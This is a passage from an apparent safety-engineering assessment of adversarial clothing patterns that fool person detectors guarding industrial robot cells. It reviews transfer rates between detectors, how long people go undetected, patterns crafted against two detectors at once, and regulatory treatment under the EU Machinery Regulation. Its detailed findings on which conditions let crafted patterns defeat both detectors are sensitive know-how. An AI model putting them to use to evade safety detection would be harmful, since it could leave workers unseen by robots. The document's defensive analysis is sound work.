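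In *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection*, Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) proposed a stricter measure of attack success for self-driving cars, which counts an attack on an image as successful only if at least one person in it has no overlapping detection box. The table shows both measures for Faster R-CNN, a detector that first proposes image regions and then classifies each one. The two crafted patterns were made against YOLOv2, and the figures are averages over eight sets of images.

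| Pattern on the person | mAP | Images with a completely undetected person |
|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 82.5% | 23.1% |
| T-SEA, an earlier attack | 53.4% | 26.0% |
| The researchers' own attack | 27.0% | 47.5% |

T-SEA transfers well when judged by mAP, scoring 29 points lower than random noise, but it leaves someone undetected in only 3% more of the images than noise does. The researchers' own pattern transfers by both measures. It leaves someone undetected in 47.5% of the images, but random noise alone accounts for almost half of that figure.

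Many attack studies instead count a detection as failed if the predicted box overlaps too little with the true one. Overlap is usually measured as the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. *AdvSerial* (Huang, Ren and colleagues, 2026) reports that, with plain white clothing, YOLOv2 "failed" in 17% of cases when the required overlap was 0.5 and in 99% when it was 0.9. An assessor who reads only a headline success rate could therefore mistake loosely fitting boxes for people the detector missed.

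The strict measure can also mislead in a robot cell. A box around only a worker's head and shoulders counts as a detection, but if the software calculates floor position from the lower edge of the box, it will place the worker too far from the camera, perhaps outside the protected zone. The assessor should therefore count stop commands that arrive in time instead of counting boxes.

### Transfer within and between detector families

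AdvSerial attacks pedestrian detectors that use elevated cameras, such as those along roads. Its pattern covers about 85% of the body, like a full set of printed clothing. For the digital tests, Huang and colleagues placed computer-generated people in front of 462 street backgrounds and rendered 3,696 images for each pattern. They counted an attack as successful if the detector reported the wrong category, gave the person a score of 0.5 or less, or drew a box whose overlap with the correct one was 0.5 or less.

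The researchers crafted patterns against five detectors and tested each pattern on the others. D-DETR is a transformer detector, so it can relate distant parts of an image to each other directly.

| Pattern crafted against | Tested on | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5 | YOLOv2 | 87% |
| YOLO detectors | Faster R-CNN | 4–30% |
| YOLO detectors | D-DETR | 16–62% |
| D-DETR | YOLO detectors | 74–75% |

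About three quarters of patterns crafted against D-DETR also succeed against a YOLO detector, but the success rate in the other direction can be as low as 16%. If the maker paired these two detectors and tested only patterns crafted against YOLO, the low rate could look like good evidence of independence.

The 4% at the lower end of the Faster R-CNN range is not evidence of transfer, because plain white, grey and random clothing made the same detector fail in about 6% of cases. The upper end is harder to interpret, because the transfer results give at most 30% success for any YOLO source, but the paper's separate comparison with other attacks gives 79% on Faster R-CNN for a pattern crafted against YOLOv2. The paper does not explain the difference, so an assessor should rely on neither figure for a pair of this kind.

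Transfer can be weak even between detectors of the same family. The pattern crafted against YOLOv2, a 2017 design, made the small versions of YOLOv8 and YOLOv10 miss 36% and 33% of people, respectively, but YOLOv12 missed only 8%. All the detectors were also trained on the same public image collection, COCO. Detectors trained on different images might share fewer weaknesses, but this experiment did not test this.

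### Why published results disagree

Yan, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models*, report much stronger transfer between architectures. They tested their attack, TriPatch, which uses a square patch on the body, on seven versions of YOLO and on Faster R-CNN. With the score without a patch set to 100%, mAP fell below 45% in every combination, though this scaling makes the drop look dramatic.

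The choice of measure explains part of the contrast with AdvSerial. TriPatch's transfer results have no random-pattern control, and random noise alone reduced mAP to between 80% and 88% in the tests by Cao, Zhang and colleagues. A low mAP also doesn't measure how many people went completely undetected.

The direction of transfer in TriPatch is also uncertain. Between YOLOv2 and Faster R-CNN, mAP was 44% in one direction and 1% in the other, but the paper's table and text give opposite directions for the two figures. The text is more plausible because it makes Faster R-CNN the hardest target, and four of the five rival attacks in the paper also did least damage to Faster R-CNN. If the text is right, patterns crafted against YOLO transferred least well to Faster R-CNN in both TriPatch and AdvSerial, though the two papers report different amounts of transfer.

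The results also depend on the test images. Read the same way, Faster R-CNN's mAP under attack was 28–44% on INRIA, a small collection of pedestrian photographs, but 8–24% on COCO. A manufacturer could therefore make a pair of detectors look better by choosing different test images.

*Structured Adversarial Camouflage via Voronoi Diagrams* (2026) tested transfer only among YOLO detectors, not to other architectures. Researchers at the German institute Fraunhofer IOSB crafted camouflage patterns against one version of YOLOv10 and used unoptimised camouflage in the same colours as a control. The patterns lowered the average precision of detectors from YOLOv9 to YOLOv12 by a mean of 0.37 on a scale from 0 to 1. The drop ranged from 0.18 for the largest YOLOv9 model to 0.51 for a small YOLOv10 model. Even detectors with the same version number can react very differently, as a smaller YOLOv9 model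 lost 0.50.

The smallest YOLOv12 model lost 0.27 here, whereas AdvSerial found that YOLOv12 was barely affected, perhaps because the source here was a recent detector instead of YOLOv2. An assessor who tests a modern pair only with patterns crafted against old detectors may underestimate transfer.

Coverage appears to explain much of the difference between strong and weak attacks, but not all of it. The source detector's score fell by 0.32–0.43 when the Fraunhofer patterns covered a person's clothing, but by only 0.02–0.06 when software pasted a patch onto a person. The researchers then put the patterns optimised as pasted patches onto clothing, where they covered as much of the body as the clothing patterns, and the score still fell by only 0.06–0.08. A pattern also needs to suit the way it is worn, so enlarging a weak patch is not a fair test of a strong attack.

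MohajerAnsari, Salarpour and colleagues (2026), in *Budget-Aware Adaptive Adversarial Patches for Black-Box Object Detection*, tested patch size more directly. They attacked each detector itself, so their results concern size and not transfer, and the objects were of many kinds. Increasing the patch from 3.7% to 14.8% of the image raised success as follows:

| Detector | Patch covers 3.7% of the image | Patch covers 14.8% |
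|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5 | 48% | 71% |
| Faster R-CNN | 66% | 80% |
| YOLOS (transformer) | 36% | 55% |

Faster R-CNN was the easiest of these detectors to attack directly, although it was the hardest target for transferred patterns in AdvSerial. A maker therefore cannot treat weak transfer to a detector as evidence that it is robust, because an attacker who obtains a copy may find it easy to craft patterns on it.

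*The Unseen Adversaries* (Kumar and Agarwal, 2026) reports the weakest transfer. Kumar and Agarwal used ten patches that other researchers had crafted against older image classifiers, not detectors. On ImageNet photographs, the patches lowered the accuracy of two transformer classifiers by only about two percentage points, but lowered that of VGG-16, a conventional network, from 78% to 46%. Five object detectors (Faster R-CNN and four YOLO models) lost three to four mAP points on COCO.

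This seems to contradict AdvSerial's success rate of up to 62% on D-DETR, but the patterns and networks were very different. Kumar and Agarwal's patches targeted classifiers and covered part of an image, while AdvSerial's patterns targeted person detectors and covered most of a body. D-DETR also uses a conventional network, ResNet-50, to extract features before its transformer layers process them. Knowing from a data sheet that a detector uses a transformer is therefore little help in predicting how it will react to a pattern.

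Kumar and Agarwal also added artificial noise to the images, resembling a camera's grain in poor light, and the detectors lost 16–21 mAP points. They conclude that noise makes patches more effective. But they did not test the detectors with noise alone, so the noise may have caused most of the loss. They also did not use a blank patch as a control, so even the three to four points could come from covering part of the scene.

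No study varied the measure, test images, coverage and source detector one at a time, so it is unknown how much each contributes to the disagreement. An assessor should distrust any general transfer rate between "YOLO" and "transformers" and test the two models the maker intends to use.

### From attack success to joint misses

A published attack success rate is not c. If a pattern makes detector A fail in a share a of cases and detector B in a share b, the joint miss rate J can lie anywhere between two limits:

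larger of 0 and (a + b − 1) ≤ J ≤ smaller of a and b

Dividing J by a gives c for A's misses. Suppose a pattern defeats A in 90% of cases and B in 30%. Then J is between 20% and 30%, and c is between 22% and 33%. If the pattern defeats each detector in 50% of cases, J could be anywhere from 0 to 50%, and c anywhere from 0 to 100%. Finding the actual values requires a test that runs both detectors on the same approaches.

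In AdvSerial, a pattern crafted against YOLOv5 succeeded in about 90% of cases on YOLOv5 and 87% on YOLOv2. If both figures come from the same images, the two detectors failed together on at least about 77% of them.

A pattern crafted against one detector can work even better against another. Cao, Zhang and colleagues crafted a pattern against SSD, another fast detector, and it left at least one person completely undetected in 51% of images. The same pattern did so in 86% of images with YOLOv3-tiny, a small detector not used in crafting it. With random noise instead, the figure for YOLOv3-tiny was only 21%. A maker who tested the pattern only on SSD would therefore miss its most serious effect.

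A value of c measured with crafted patterns applies only to people who wear them. It cannot replace the c measured on ordinary recordings, because the misses have different causes and occur at different rates. The assessor should list the two values in separate rows of the assessment.

An attacker can also design a patch against several detectors at once. In *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2026), patches optimised jointly against two detectors substantially reduced the performance of others not used in the optimisation. An attacker with copies of both detectors in the robot cell could target both directly, without relying on accidental transfer. The result is for unseen detectors, however, and does not show how often the two source detectors miss together.

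Patterns crafted against two models can still fail. Shrestha and colleagues optimised their vehicle patterns jointly against one detector and one segmentation network, which labels every pixel. On each of the four detectors they tested, the patterns' success rate was no more than 2.6 percentage points above that of a control of the same size. The patterns had to fit on a vehicle roof and use printable colours, which left less design freedom than a digital patch allows. A transfer test should still include patterns crafted against both detectors in the cell, because only these target joint misses directly.

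### Choosing detectors for the test

An attacker who has a copy of neither detector may craft a pattern against a different one. The number of detectors the attacker could use is practically unlimited, and Cox and Bunzel (2025) argue in *Quantifying the Risk of Transferred Black Box Attacks* that nobody can test them all.

Cox and Bunzel start from earlier findings that crafted inputs fill large connected regions in the space of possible images, and that those that transfer can vary in about 25 independent directions. The more directions there are, the more likely the regions of two networks are to overlap. A complete test would have to find every overlap between the target network's regions and those of every possible source network, which Cox and Bunzel consider infeasible. They also cite a proof that a related optimisation problem is too hard to solve efficiently in general.

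The argument rules out mapping every weakness, but an assessor can estimate how often a defined set of patterns succeeds without doing so. The proof is also weak support because it concerns training a classifier on data that contain outliers. It remains convincing that a finite test can reveal a dangerous pattern but cannot show that none exists.

Cox and Bunzel therefore propose choosing source networks that vary in their similarity to the target, measured by CKA score. At least one source should be very similar to the target and at least one very different, and there should be more than two sources, preferably five or more. As starting points, they suggest a score of 0.55 or higher for similar networks and 0.35 or lower for different ones. These values are near the two ends of the range that Klause and Bunzel measured.

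The proposal makes it harder for a maker to choose only sources whose patterns transfer badly. But Cox and Bunzel report no experiment showing that their selection finds more transferable patterns than random selection, and the thresholds come from image classifiers. For the robot cell, the assessor could choose one source similar to A, one similar to B and at least three others, including some unlike either detector. The assessor should then test each pattern on both detectors at once, because a source similar to A may be quite unlike B.

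The set of sources also needs updating when the maker hardens detector A, because old results do not show whether patterns crafted against the new version will transfer to B. *Higher-Order Adversarial Patches for Real-Time Object Detectors* (2026) crafted patches against detectors already trained to resist earlier patches, then tested the new patches on 21 ordinary YOLO detectors. Later generations of patches tended to do more damage under one training schedule and less under another.

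### Printed patterns in a robot cell

Printed patterns can fool a detector on video. Huang and colleagues recorded people with surveillance cameras mounted three metres high indoors and five metres high outdoors. YOLOv5 missed the person in about 75% of 525 images of people wearing a pattern crafted against it. It detected people in ordinary clothing almost every time. The pattern was tested on the detector it was crafted against, so the result does not show that printed patterns transfer equally well to other detectors.

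The detector found 36% of people who walked while wearing the pattern but only 9% of those who stood still, probably because moving limbs gave it more to recognise. It may therefore be most likely to miss a worker who enters a cell after they stop to stand at a machine.

Single-frame results overstate the danger if one detection is enough to stop the robot. If a detector recognised a walking person in 36% of frames, and the frames were independent, the chance of missing the person in ten frames in a row would be about 1%. But consecutive frames resemble each other, so the real chance is higher. Many designers also require several detections in a row to avoid false stops. If the frames were independent, the chance of detecting the person in any three consecutive frames would be only about 5%.

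The longest continuous gap in detection is therefore a better measure. In a simulated video from a camera 4.5 metres high, YOLOv2 typically missed a person in AdvSerial clothing for up to 11 frames in a row, and in the worst sequence for about 29. At 25 frames per second, these gaps last 0.4 and 1.2 seconds, long enough for a person to walk 0.7 and 1.9 metres.

Software that tracks people between frames may not close such gaps. With the DeepSORT tracker, the longest gap grew from 10 frames to 74, about three seconds at the same frame rate. With QDTrack, which relies more on similarities between frames, the longest gap was 13 frames. The assessor should test the complete channel, including its tracker and stop rule.

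Cao, Zhang and colleagues also measured detection gaps by driving a car at about 7 km/h towards a person with a printed A4 sheet on the chest. YOLOv4-tiny recognised the person reliably when the sheet was blank. With the team's own pattern, it missed the person for 2.3 seconds without interruption, including the last four metres before contact. Three older patterns caused gaps of only 0.17 to 0.40 seconds. The demonstration was simple, with a standing person facing the camera, but a worker could walk 3.7 metres in 2.3 seconds, far enough to cross many cells.

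Steep camera angles offer limited protection. Huang and colleagues recommend downward angles steeper than 45 degrees, because the head and shoulders then hide part of the pattern. In their simulation, however, the attack succeeded almost every time at angles of up to 60 degrees, and in 57% of cases between 80 and 90 degrees. Two older patterns with a more uniform texture had success rates above about 75% at those steepest angles, because the cloth on the shoulders remained visible. A very steep view also makes people in ordinary clothes harder to recognise.

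Cameras on opposite walls may help more. In the printed tests, patterns crafted against YOLOv2 and YOLOv3 almost stopped working from some directions behind the wearer. The simulation had shown at least 95% success from behind, so this protection would have gone unnoticed without printed garments. Huang and colleagues recommend overlapping cameras for the same reason, but did not test whether a second camera detects a person the first misses. In the cell, the volunteer should turn slowly while both cameras record, because the pair fails only if the pattern works against both cameras at the same moment.

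Tests of crafted patterns need a separate control for lighting. In one set of test scenes, a detector missed 6% of people without a pattern on a sunny day and 31% on a clear night. With a pattern crafted against YOLOv2, it missed 42% and 79%. Darkness alone therefore accounts for a large part of the night-time misses, although the pattern also adds more misses at night than by day.

Distance can change the result. Huang and colleagues found that Faster R-CNN and D-DETR resisted the patterns better at close range than farther away. Yan and colleagues tested a printed patch 24 centimetres square at 0.5, 1 and 1.5 metres, and it worked better at the two longer distances. Volunteers should therefore follow the real walking routes through the cell instead of standing in one spot.

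A printed attack that fails to transfer is weak evidence against transfer unless the test is large enough. Shrestha and colleagues detected no transfer with their printed vehicle patterns, but calculated that the true rate could still be as high as 13.3%, so the test could not rule out the 12.1% predicted by their simulation. At 95% confidence, 21 independent attempts without a success give the same upper limit. To support a limit of 2% on joint misses caused by a particular set of printed patterns, the assessor would need 149 independent approaches without a joint miss.

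## Whether crafted inputs can be given a failure rate

To turn a transfer test result into a failure rate, an assessor also needs to know how often someone will enter the cell wearing a crafted pattern, which cannot be measured by testing the detectors.

### Why β needs a stable mix of causes

β is a share of failures, so its value depends on the causes behind them. Suppose that dust clogging both computers accounts for one dangerous failure in 50, and that all the others affect one channel only. β is then 2%. In a flour mill, dust might account for one failure in five, which would raise β to 20% with exactly the same equipment. The model still works there, because an engineer can find out how dusty the mill is, and the dust will not change its behaviour when the maker fits better filters.

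If the maker retrains detector B to resist a known adversarial pattern, an attacker can craft a new one against the retrained version. Workers, by contrast, go on crouching in much the same way after B is retrained on crouching workers. Failure statistics can therefore describe how a pair of detectors performs in ordinary work, but they are a poor guide to what an attacker will try next.

### A natural part and a crafted part

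The hourly rate of joint misses is the sum of two products:

Joint misses per hour = n × p × c + e × s × t

The natural part is the product of the number of ordinary entries per hour (n), the share of those people the first detector misses (p) and the conditional miss share (c). In the crafted part, e is the number of entries per hour by people wearing a crafted pattern. The first detector misses a share s of these people, and the second misses a share t of those the first missed.

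In the earlier example, 2.5 people entered per hour, each detector missed one in 1,000, and c was one half, so the natural part is 2.5 × 0.001 × 0.5, or 1.25 × 10⁻³ joint misses per hour. The crafted part uses the invented test results for the pattern crafted against both detectors. Detector A missed 130 of 200 approaches, and B missed 118 of the same 130. That makes s 65% and t 91%, so both detectors miss the wearer in 59% of approaches, with a 95% confidence interval of about 52% to 66%.

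The assessor has measured everything except e. The table uses several values of e for a cell that runs around the clock. Its last column assumes a much better pair of detectors, which misses only one person in a million during ordinary work.

| Assumed exposure | Crafted joint misses per hour | Share of all joint misses, present pair | Share of all joint misses, better pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Once in ten years | 6.7 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.5% | 73% |
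| Once a year | 6.7 × 10⁻⁵ | 5% | 96% |
| Once a month | 8.1 × 10⁻⁴ | 39% | 99.7% |
| Once per shift | 7.4 × 10⁻² | 98% | almost 100% |

For the present pair, crafted patterns may cause almost none or nearly all of the joint misses, depending on how often the detectors are exposed to them, and that rate has to be assumed. Improving the detectors on ordinary scenes makes the total depend more on that assumption, because crafted patterns then cause most joint misses even at one exposure in ten years. A single c for all misses would also depend on the assumed rate. It would be 50% with no attacker and 90% with one exposure per shift, although the two networks are the same.

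Keeping the failure rate from crafted inputs below 10⁻⁶ per hour, the upper limit for PL d, would require no more than one exposure every 67 years. The PL e limit would allow no more than one every 673 years.

A maker might try to support such a figure with experience. If 500 cells had run for two years without anyone wearing a crafted pattern, the 95% upper limit would be one exposure per cell in about 334 years, and the crafted part would be at most 2 × 10⁻⁷ per hour. But someone would have had to look for the patterns, because a person whom both detectors miss appears in neither log. The past rate could also stop being valid if someone published a pattern that defeats this pair, or a clothing company sold it as a joke, because exposure could then rise at all 500 cells in the same month.

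Cox and Bunzel propose using regression to estimate the wider risk of transferred attacks from results on a few source networks. Better testing of this kind could improve the figures for s and t, but e would still be missing.

### Crafted patterns as a sign of shared weakness

Some assessors may want to count transfer against the pair even if nobody will ever attack the cell. They would argue that a pattern crafted against A probably could not defeat B unless the networks had learned something in common. This shared feature would be a coupling factor, and it might also be triggered by objects common in factories, such as printed shirts, warning signs and stickers. If they are right, a one-day transfer test could give early warning of joint misses that would take years to record.

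The argument assumes that ordinary variation will also trigger any weakness an attacker can find. Sutton, Zhou and colleagues tested a version of this assumption on image classifiers in *How adversarial attacks can disrupt seemingly stable accurate classifiers* (2024). They first looked for the smallest change along the network's gradient that caused a wrong answer. Then they tried 2,000 random changes on each vulnerable image, at several multiples of the crafted change's size. They counted an image as affected if any of the 2,000 altered the answer, which makes random changes look more harmful than they usually are.

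| Test images | Vulnerable to a crafted change | Of these, upset by random changes up to twice as large | Up to five times | Up to ten times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, small colour photographs | 90% | 0.17% | 2.6% | 41% |
| Fashion MNIST, items of clothing | 53% | 0.09% | 13% | 57% |
| German traffic signs | 77% | 0.36% | 5.1% | 36% |
| ImageNet photographs, ResNet50 network | 94% | not tested | not tested | 2.5% |
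| ImageNet photographs, VGG19 network | 97% | not tested | not tested | 1.4% |

The first three rows give medians over several networks, each trained to tell two classes apart. The networks in the last two rows chose among 1,000 classes.

Geometry explains much of the difference. An image can be treated as a point in a space with one dimension for every number in the image, and the boundary between two answers as a flat surface a short distance away. A crafted change moves the point straight towards the surface, while a random change is spread over all N dimensions, so only about 1/√N of its length points that way. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 numbers, so a random change ten times as long as the crafted one typically covers only 18% of the distance. For a detector's image of 640 by 640 pixels, it would cover about 1%.

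Sutton and colleagues proved that, near a flat decision boundary, the chance that a random change causes an error falls exponentially as the number of dimensions grows. Their networks made errors more often than this result predicts, probably because real boundaries are curved or lie closer in some other direction. Even so, a network can be vulnerable to crafted changes on almost every image and still withstand nearly all random ones. Adding random noise during training did little to reduce the networks' vulnerability to crafted changes, and it lowered their accuracy considerably.

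These results are strong evidence against using a transfer rate to predict accidental misses. They leave the question open for clothing, because a shop-bought shirt is not random noise. Its print might show stripes, a face or a large dog, and detectors have learned to respond to such shapes. The reflective strips that caused failures in two of the three cars in the IIHS braking tests are a better guide to accidental misses in the factory, because nobody had optimised them to fool a camera. But the cameras may not have caused those failures, and the strips had no known connection with any crafted pattern.

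Random changes also become more dangerous when an image lies very close to the boundary. In a second model with no gap between the images and the boundary, Sutton and colleagues found that random changes caused errors at a rate that did not shrink as dimensions were added. A worker crouching in poor light, with a score of 0.51 and a threshold of 0.5, is in roughly this position, and a crease in the overalls might be enough to lose the detection. But such inputs are naturally hard, and recordings of ordinary work already include their effect on c. An assessor who raised c again because of a transfer test might count the same weakness twice.

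A high transfer rate is still a good reason to look for accidental triggers. Volunteers can spend a day approaching the detectors in printed shirts from several shops and in the site's own high-visibility vests, with posters and signs behind them. Any approaches that both detectors miss then belong in the natural part, weighted by how often people wear such clothes.

### Refusing all credit because of an adversary

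A stricter assessor could argue that averages are irrelevant once someone chooses the input. Even if B missed only 2% of the people A misses in ordinary work, an attacker would look for a pattern that makes both detectors miss. In the example, the attacker found one with which B missed 91% of the people A missed. Cox and Bunzel argue that no test can cover every possible source network, so passing a transfer test doesn't rule out another such pattern. Category 3 treats several faults with a common cause as one fault, so if a single shirt defeated both detectors, the design could not claim the category.

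If applied consistently, this argument would also deny redundancy credit to conventional equipment. Someone with the key to a control cabinet could bridge both channels of a light curtain with wire. The light curtain still gets redundancy credit because that credit concerns failures that nobody causes deliberately. A lock on the cabinet guards against tampering.

The comparison is not entirely fair to the stricter assessor, since locks don't protect against a pattern printed on a shirt. An attacker can design the pattern at home without touching the machine, and the wearer may not know what it does. This makes refusal more reasonable for a robot at a trade fair or in a loading bay, where strangers come and go, particularly if both detectors are public models that anyone can download. Refusal is much less convincing for a locked cell that a dozen trained employees enter in plain company overalls.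 Refusing all credit would also ignore the second channel's ability to stop the robot when the first camera freezes.

Motive also affects the exposure. The wearer is the person the robot might hit, so a saboteur would have to persuade or trick someone else into putting on the shirt. Workers may have a more ordinary motive, which is to avoid stoppages. If the robot stops ten times a shift and someone discovers a shirt that keeps it running while they clear a jam, colleagues would soon want one too. Exposure would then be closer to once per shift than to once in ten years.

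### Leaving crafted inputs to security

Many safety engineers would keep crafted inputs out of the PFH and pass them to security specialists. The PFH covers only random hardware failures. It already leaves out ordinary misses, such as failing to detect a crouching worker, so it would be odd to include attacks.

In December 2025, the European standards body CENELEC circulated a draft of EN 50742, a standard on protecting machinery against corruption, that takes a similar view of malicious attempts in general. According to its introduction, the probability that someone will use a vulnerability maliciously "cannot be predicted", and a manufacturer can assess the risk only by its effect on functional safety. An assessor following this approach would leave e blank in the formula above and report s × t. The report would state that the pair misses 59% of people who wear the tested pattern, without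 converting this into an hourly rate.

That is the right way to treat the number, but the manufacturer must still decide how much protection the cell needs. IBF Solutions' *Planned standard for protection against corruption* explains that, under the draft, the manufacturer rates how exposed the machine is, how capable an attacker would have to be and how much time the attacker would have. Together, the ratings give one of four security levels, from SRSL0 for completely isolated networks to SRSL3 for a highly probable or almost certain attack. An attacker crafting a shirt has unlimited time, because the work is done elsewhere. The skill required depends on whether copies of the detectors are available, and the exposure depends on who may enter the cell.

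A security specialist may not consider patterned clothing part of the job. The measures IBF Solutions lists include closing unused ports, authenticating users, signing software and checking that nobody has altered data between components. All of them could work perfectly while the camera sends an authentic picture of a person in a patterned shirt and the unaltered network misses that person. Nobody then examines the case if the safety assessor has excluded it as a security matter.

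Doran's *Security and Safety Aspects of AI in Industry Applications* avoids this gap by treating crafted changes to an image as both security vulnerabilities and threats to safety integrity. *Combating vulnerabilities with standards*, from KAN, the German commission that represents occupational safety in standardisation, describes a workable division of labour in which engineers first identify the hazards of the machine without any protective measures, then choose the measures and protect them against corruption. In the cell, the hazard is still a blow from the robot, and the shirt is one more thing that can make the protection against it fail. The safety assessor should therefore keep the case on the list until someone has answered it, even if that person is a security specialist.

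### What the Machinery Regulation requires

The Machinery Regulation 2023/1230 applies from 20 January 2027, according to EU-OSHA, the EU's agency for safety at work. Some older texts give 14 January, but the Official Journal of the European Union's *Corrigendum to Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* changed the date.

In CECIMO's *Joint industry call on cybersecurity and Machinery Regulation* (2026), the machine tool association and other industry groups asked the Commission to postpone two security requirements, sections 1.1.9 and 1.2.1(f), until 11 December 2027, arguing that the necessary standards would arrive too late. IBF Solutions' *Joint industry statement on MR requirements* reports that trade unions had already opposed an earlier request for postponement in November 2025, arguing that companies that had been unwilling to prepare would not do so with more time either. The EU amended the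 Regulation in July 2026, but none of the changes reproduced in *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* moves the January date.

On an ordinary reading, section 1.1.9, on protection against corruption, does not cover the shirt. In the consolidated text on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, the section covers devices that someone connects to the machine, hardware that carries signals or data for access to critical software, and the critical software and data themselves. The manufacturer must protect the hardware, software and data against accidental and intentional corruption, and the machine must collect evidence of interventions in its software. The shirt does not connect to the machine or alter stored data. One could call the camera image "data", but the image accurately records what was in front of the camera.

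Section 1.2.1(a) fits much better. It requires control systems to withstand intended and unintended external influences, where appropriate to the circumstances and the risks. Those influences include "reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts from third parties" that lead to a hazardous situation. The industry groups did not mention this clause in their January request, so the postponement they sought would not have affected it.

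The Regulation deals separately with reasonably foreseeable misuse, which it defines as use not intended in the instructions but which may result from "readily predictable human behaviour". Section 1.1.2 requires the manufacturer to take such misuse into account in the design. The provision that applies to a patterned shirt therefore depends on who wears it and why.

| Situation | Most relevant provision | Does it apply? |
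|---|---|---|
| A visitor's shop-bought shirt happens to defeat both detectors | 1.2.1(a), unintended external influence | Yes, as far as the circumstances and risks warrant |
| A worker wears a crafted shirt to avoid stops while clearing jams | 1.1.2, foreseeable misuse | Yes, if such behaviour is readily predictable |
| An outsider gives a worker a crafted shirt in order to cause an injury | 1.2.1(a), malicious attempt | Yes, if the attempt is reasonably foreseeable |
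| Someone replaces a detector's weights over the network | 1.1.9, corruption of software or data | Yes, but this attack needs no shirt |

The words "reasonably foreseeable" leave room for dispute. Researchers have published printed patterns that defeat well-known detectors, so a maker who uses one of those detectors can hardly call such an attack unforeseeable. An attack by a stranger on a locked cell with unpublished detectors is harder to foresee. The Regulation sets no probability above which an attempt becomes foreseeable, so the assessor has to give reasons for the judgement.

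Official guidance on these clauses is still provisional. IBF Solutions' *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* reports that the Commission's expert group endorsed a chapter on sections 1.1.9 and 1.2.1(a) and (f) on 5 November 2026. In October, the editorial group had not yet fully agreed on the guidance for AI-based safety functions. The guide is not legally binding, but an assessor should check the chapter before relying on the classification in the table.

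The July 2026 amending regulation, also on EUR-Lex, lists vulnerability to third-party attacks among the risks that the EU AI Act's high-risk requirements address, but it removed machinery from the direct scope of those requirements. The Commission must add corresponding requirements to the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. In the meantime, manufacturers may rely on AI Act standards.

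In *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers*, Ståhl and Romani (2026) object on behalf of European trade unions that standards cannot create a protection the law does not guarantee. Their concern is justified for matters such as training data quality. For the shirt, the gap in legal protection is smaller than their article suggests, because section 1.2.1(a) will already apply to foreseeable attacks.

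The maker's cheapest option would be to add a line to the instructions allowing only plain overalls in the cell. This would probably reduce exposure, but section 1.1.2 ranks informing users about remaining risks last, after safer design and protective measures. The maker would first have to consider whether a different second channel could detect the person in the shirt.

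## Choosing a second channel that fails differently

The maker could make the second channel slightly different from the first, by retraining the same network, or very different, by replacing the camera with a laser scanner. The table lists seven options, from least to most different. A design can combine several of them.

| Second channel | Shared causes it removes | Shared causes that remain | Main cost |
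|---|---|---|---|
| Same network, new random starting weights | Almost none | Nearly all | One more training run |
| Different architecture | Some weaknesses of the network design, and the backbone if that changes too | Training images, labels, light, viewpoint | Developing and maintaining a second model |
| Separate training images | Gaps and label errors found in only one collection | Gaps in both collections, light, viewpoint | Collecting and labelling images, possibly lower accuracy |
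| Training that penalises shared weaknesses | Some features open to crafted patterns | Light, viewpoint, missing postures | More computation, joint training of both networks |
| Another camera position | Objects that hide a person from one side, some glare | Darkness, missing postures | Mounting, calibration, images from the new angle |
| Another sensor type with a learned detector | Dependence on visible light and printed colours | Hidden people, missing postures, definition of a person | A new sensor and new labelled data |
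| No learned component | Everything that comes from training | Hidden people, wrongly drawn zones, shared power or contactors | A less flexible layout, stops for any object |

### Changing the network or its training data

Retraining from new starting weights is easy but achieves very little. It barely changed the error correlations that Gottschalk and colleagues measured in small classifiers. In *AdROD*, Wu, Guo and colleagues (2026) tried a more elaborate version on object detectors for cars, generating ten variants of a YOLO detector for every camera frame, each with slightly different weights. A digital patch on a stop sign defeated the original detector in 73% of images and the ten variants together in 61%, even though a correct detection by any one variant would have been enough.

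A different architecture can help more. *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness* (Elmecker-Plakolm, Szpruch and colleagues, 2026) counts how many distinct crafted inputs an attacker needs to defeat a given share of a group of networks. For a pair of detectors, the count is one if a single pattern defeats both, and two if each needs its own.

One study compared three groups of networks that recognise handwritten digits. Networks in the first group differed only in their starting weights. Those in the second also differed in training images, augmentation and training settings, and those in the third differed in architecture as well. An attacker needed substantially more distinct attacks against the third group than against either of the others. The third group's networks were also the most accurate, at 99.2% on average compared with about 98%, so some of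 the advantage may come from better individual networks. The result also may not carry over to factory scenes, which are far more complex than digits.

Two architectures with the same backbone would lose part of this benefit. Wiedeman and Wang built a network that splits into two paths. Each path compresses and rebuilds the image, and a classifier then labels the result. They attacked both paths at once, with the paths sharing four of their six layers, then two, then none. The fewer layers the paths shared, the more often at least one path gave the right answer. The images were small, but the result supports asking for separate backbones.

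An attacker can prepare for a change of architecture by crafting one pattern against several networks. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (2026), a review with its own tests, reports that such patterns consistently work well on conventional convolutional networks, but their success on transformers varies more. Pairing a conventional detector with a transformer may therefore make an attack harder, but it doesn't guarantee protection. In the tests by Huang and colleagues, patterns crafted against a transformer detector worked on YOLO detectors about three quarters of the time.

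In experiments by Gottschalk and colleagues, training the networks on separate images made their errors less correlated but also made them less accurate, so they erred together about as often as before or more often. A maker would need to collect additional images instead of splitting an existing collection. The money is probably best spent photographing people in the postures and light that the first detector handles badly.

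Labelling can introduce a shared cause of failure even when the two detectors are trained on different photographs. Drawing boxes by hand is expensive, so a team may have a large existing network draw them first. If both teams use the same network, both detectors learn to repeat its mistakes. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues trained 20 different digit classifiers on 240,000 images labelled by a single network. An attacker then needed fewer distinct attacks to defeat 85% of the group, although each classifier was about as easy to defeat as before.

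The effect also appeared in language models. After a group of eight learned from the answers of one model, DeepSeek-R1, the average number of attacks needed to defeat all eight fell from 5.4 to 4.1. An assessor who tests each detector alone could easily miss this kind of change, and so should ask both teams which model, if any, labelled their images.

### Training two networks to have different weaknesses

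Between 2019 and 2021, researchers published four well-known methods for training a group of image classifiers so that an attack on one would not transfer to the others.

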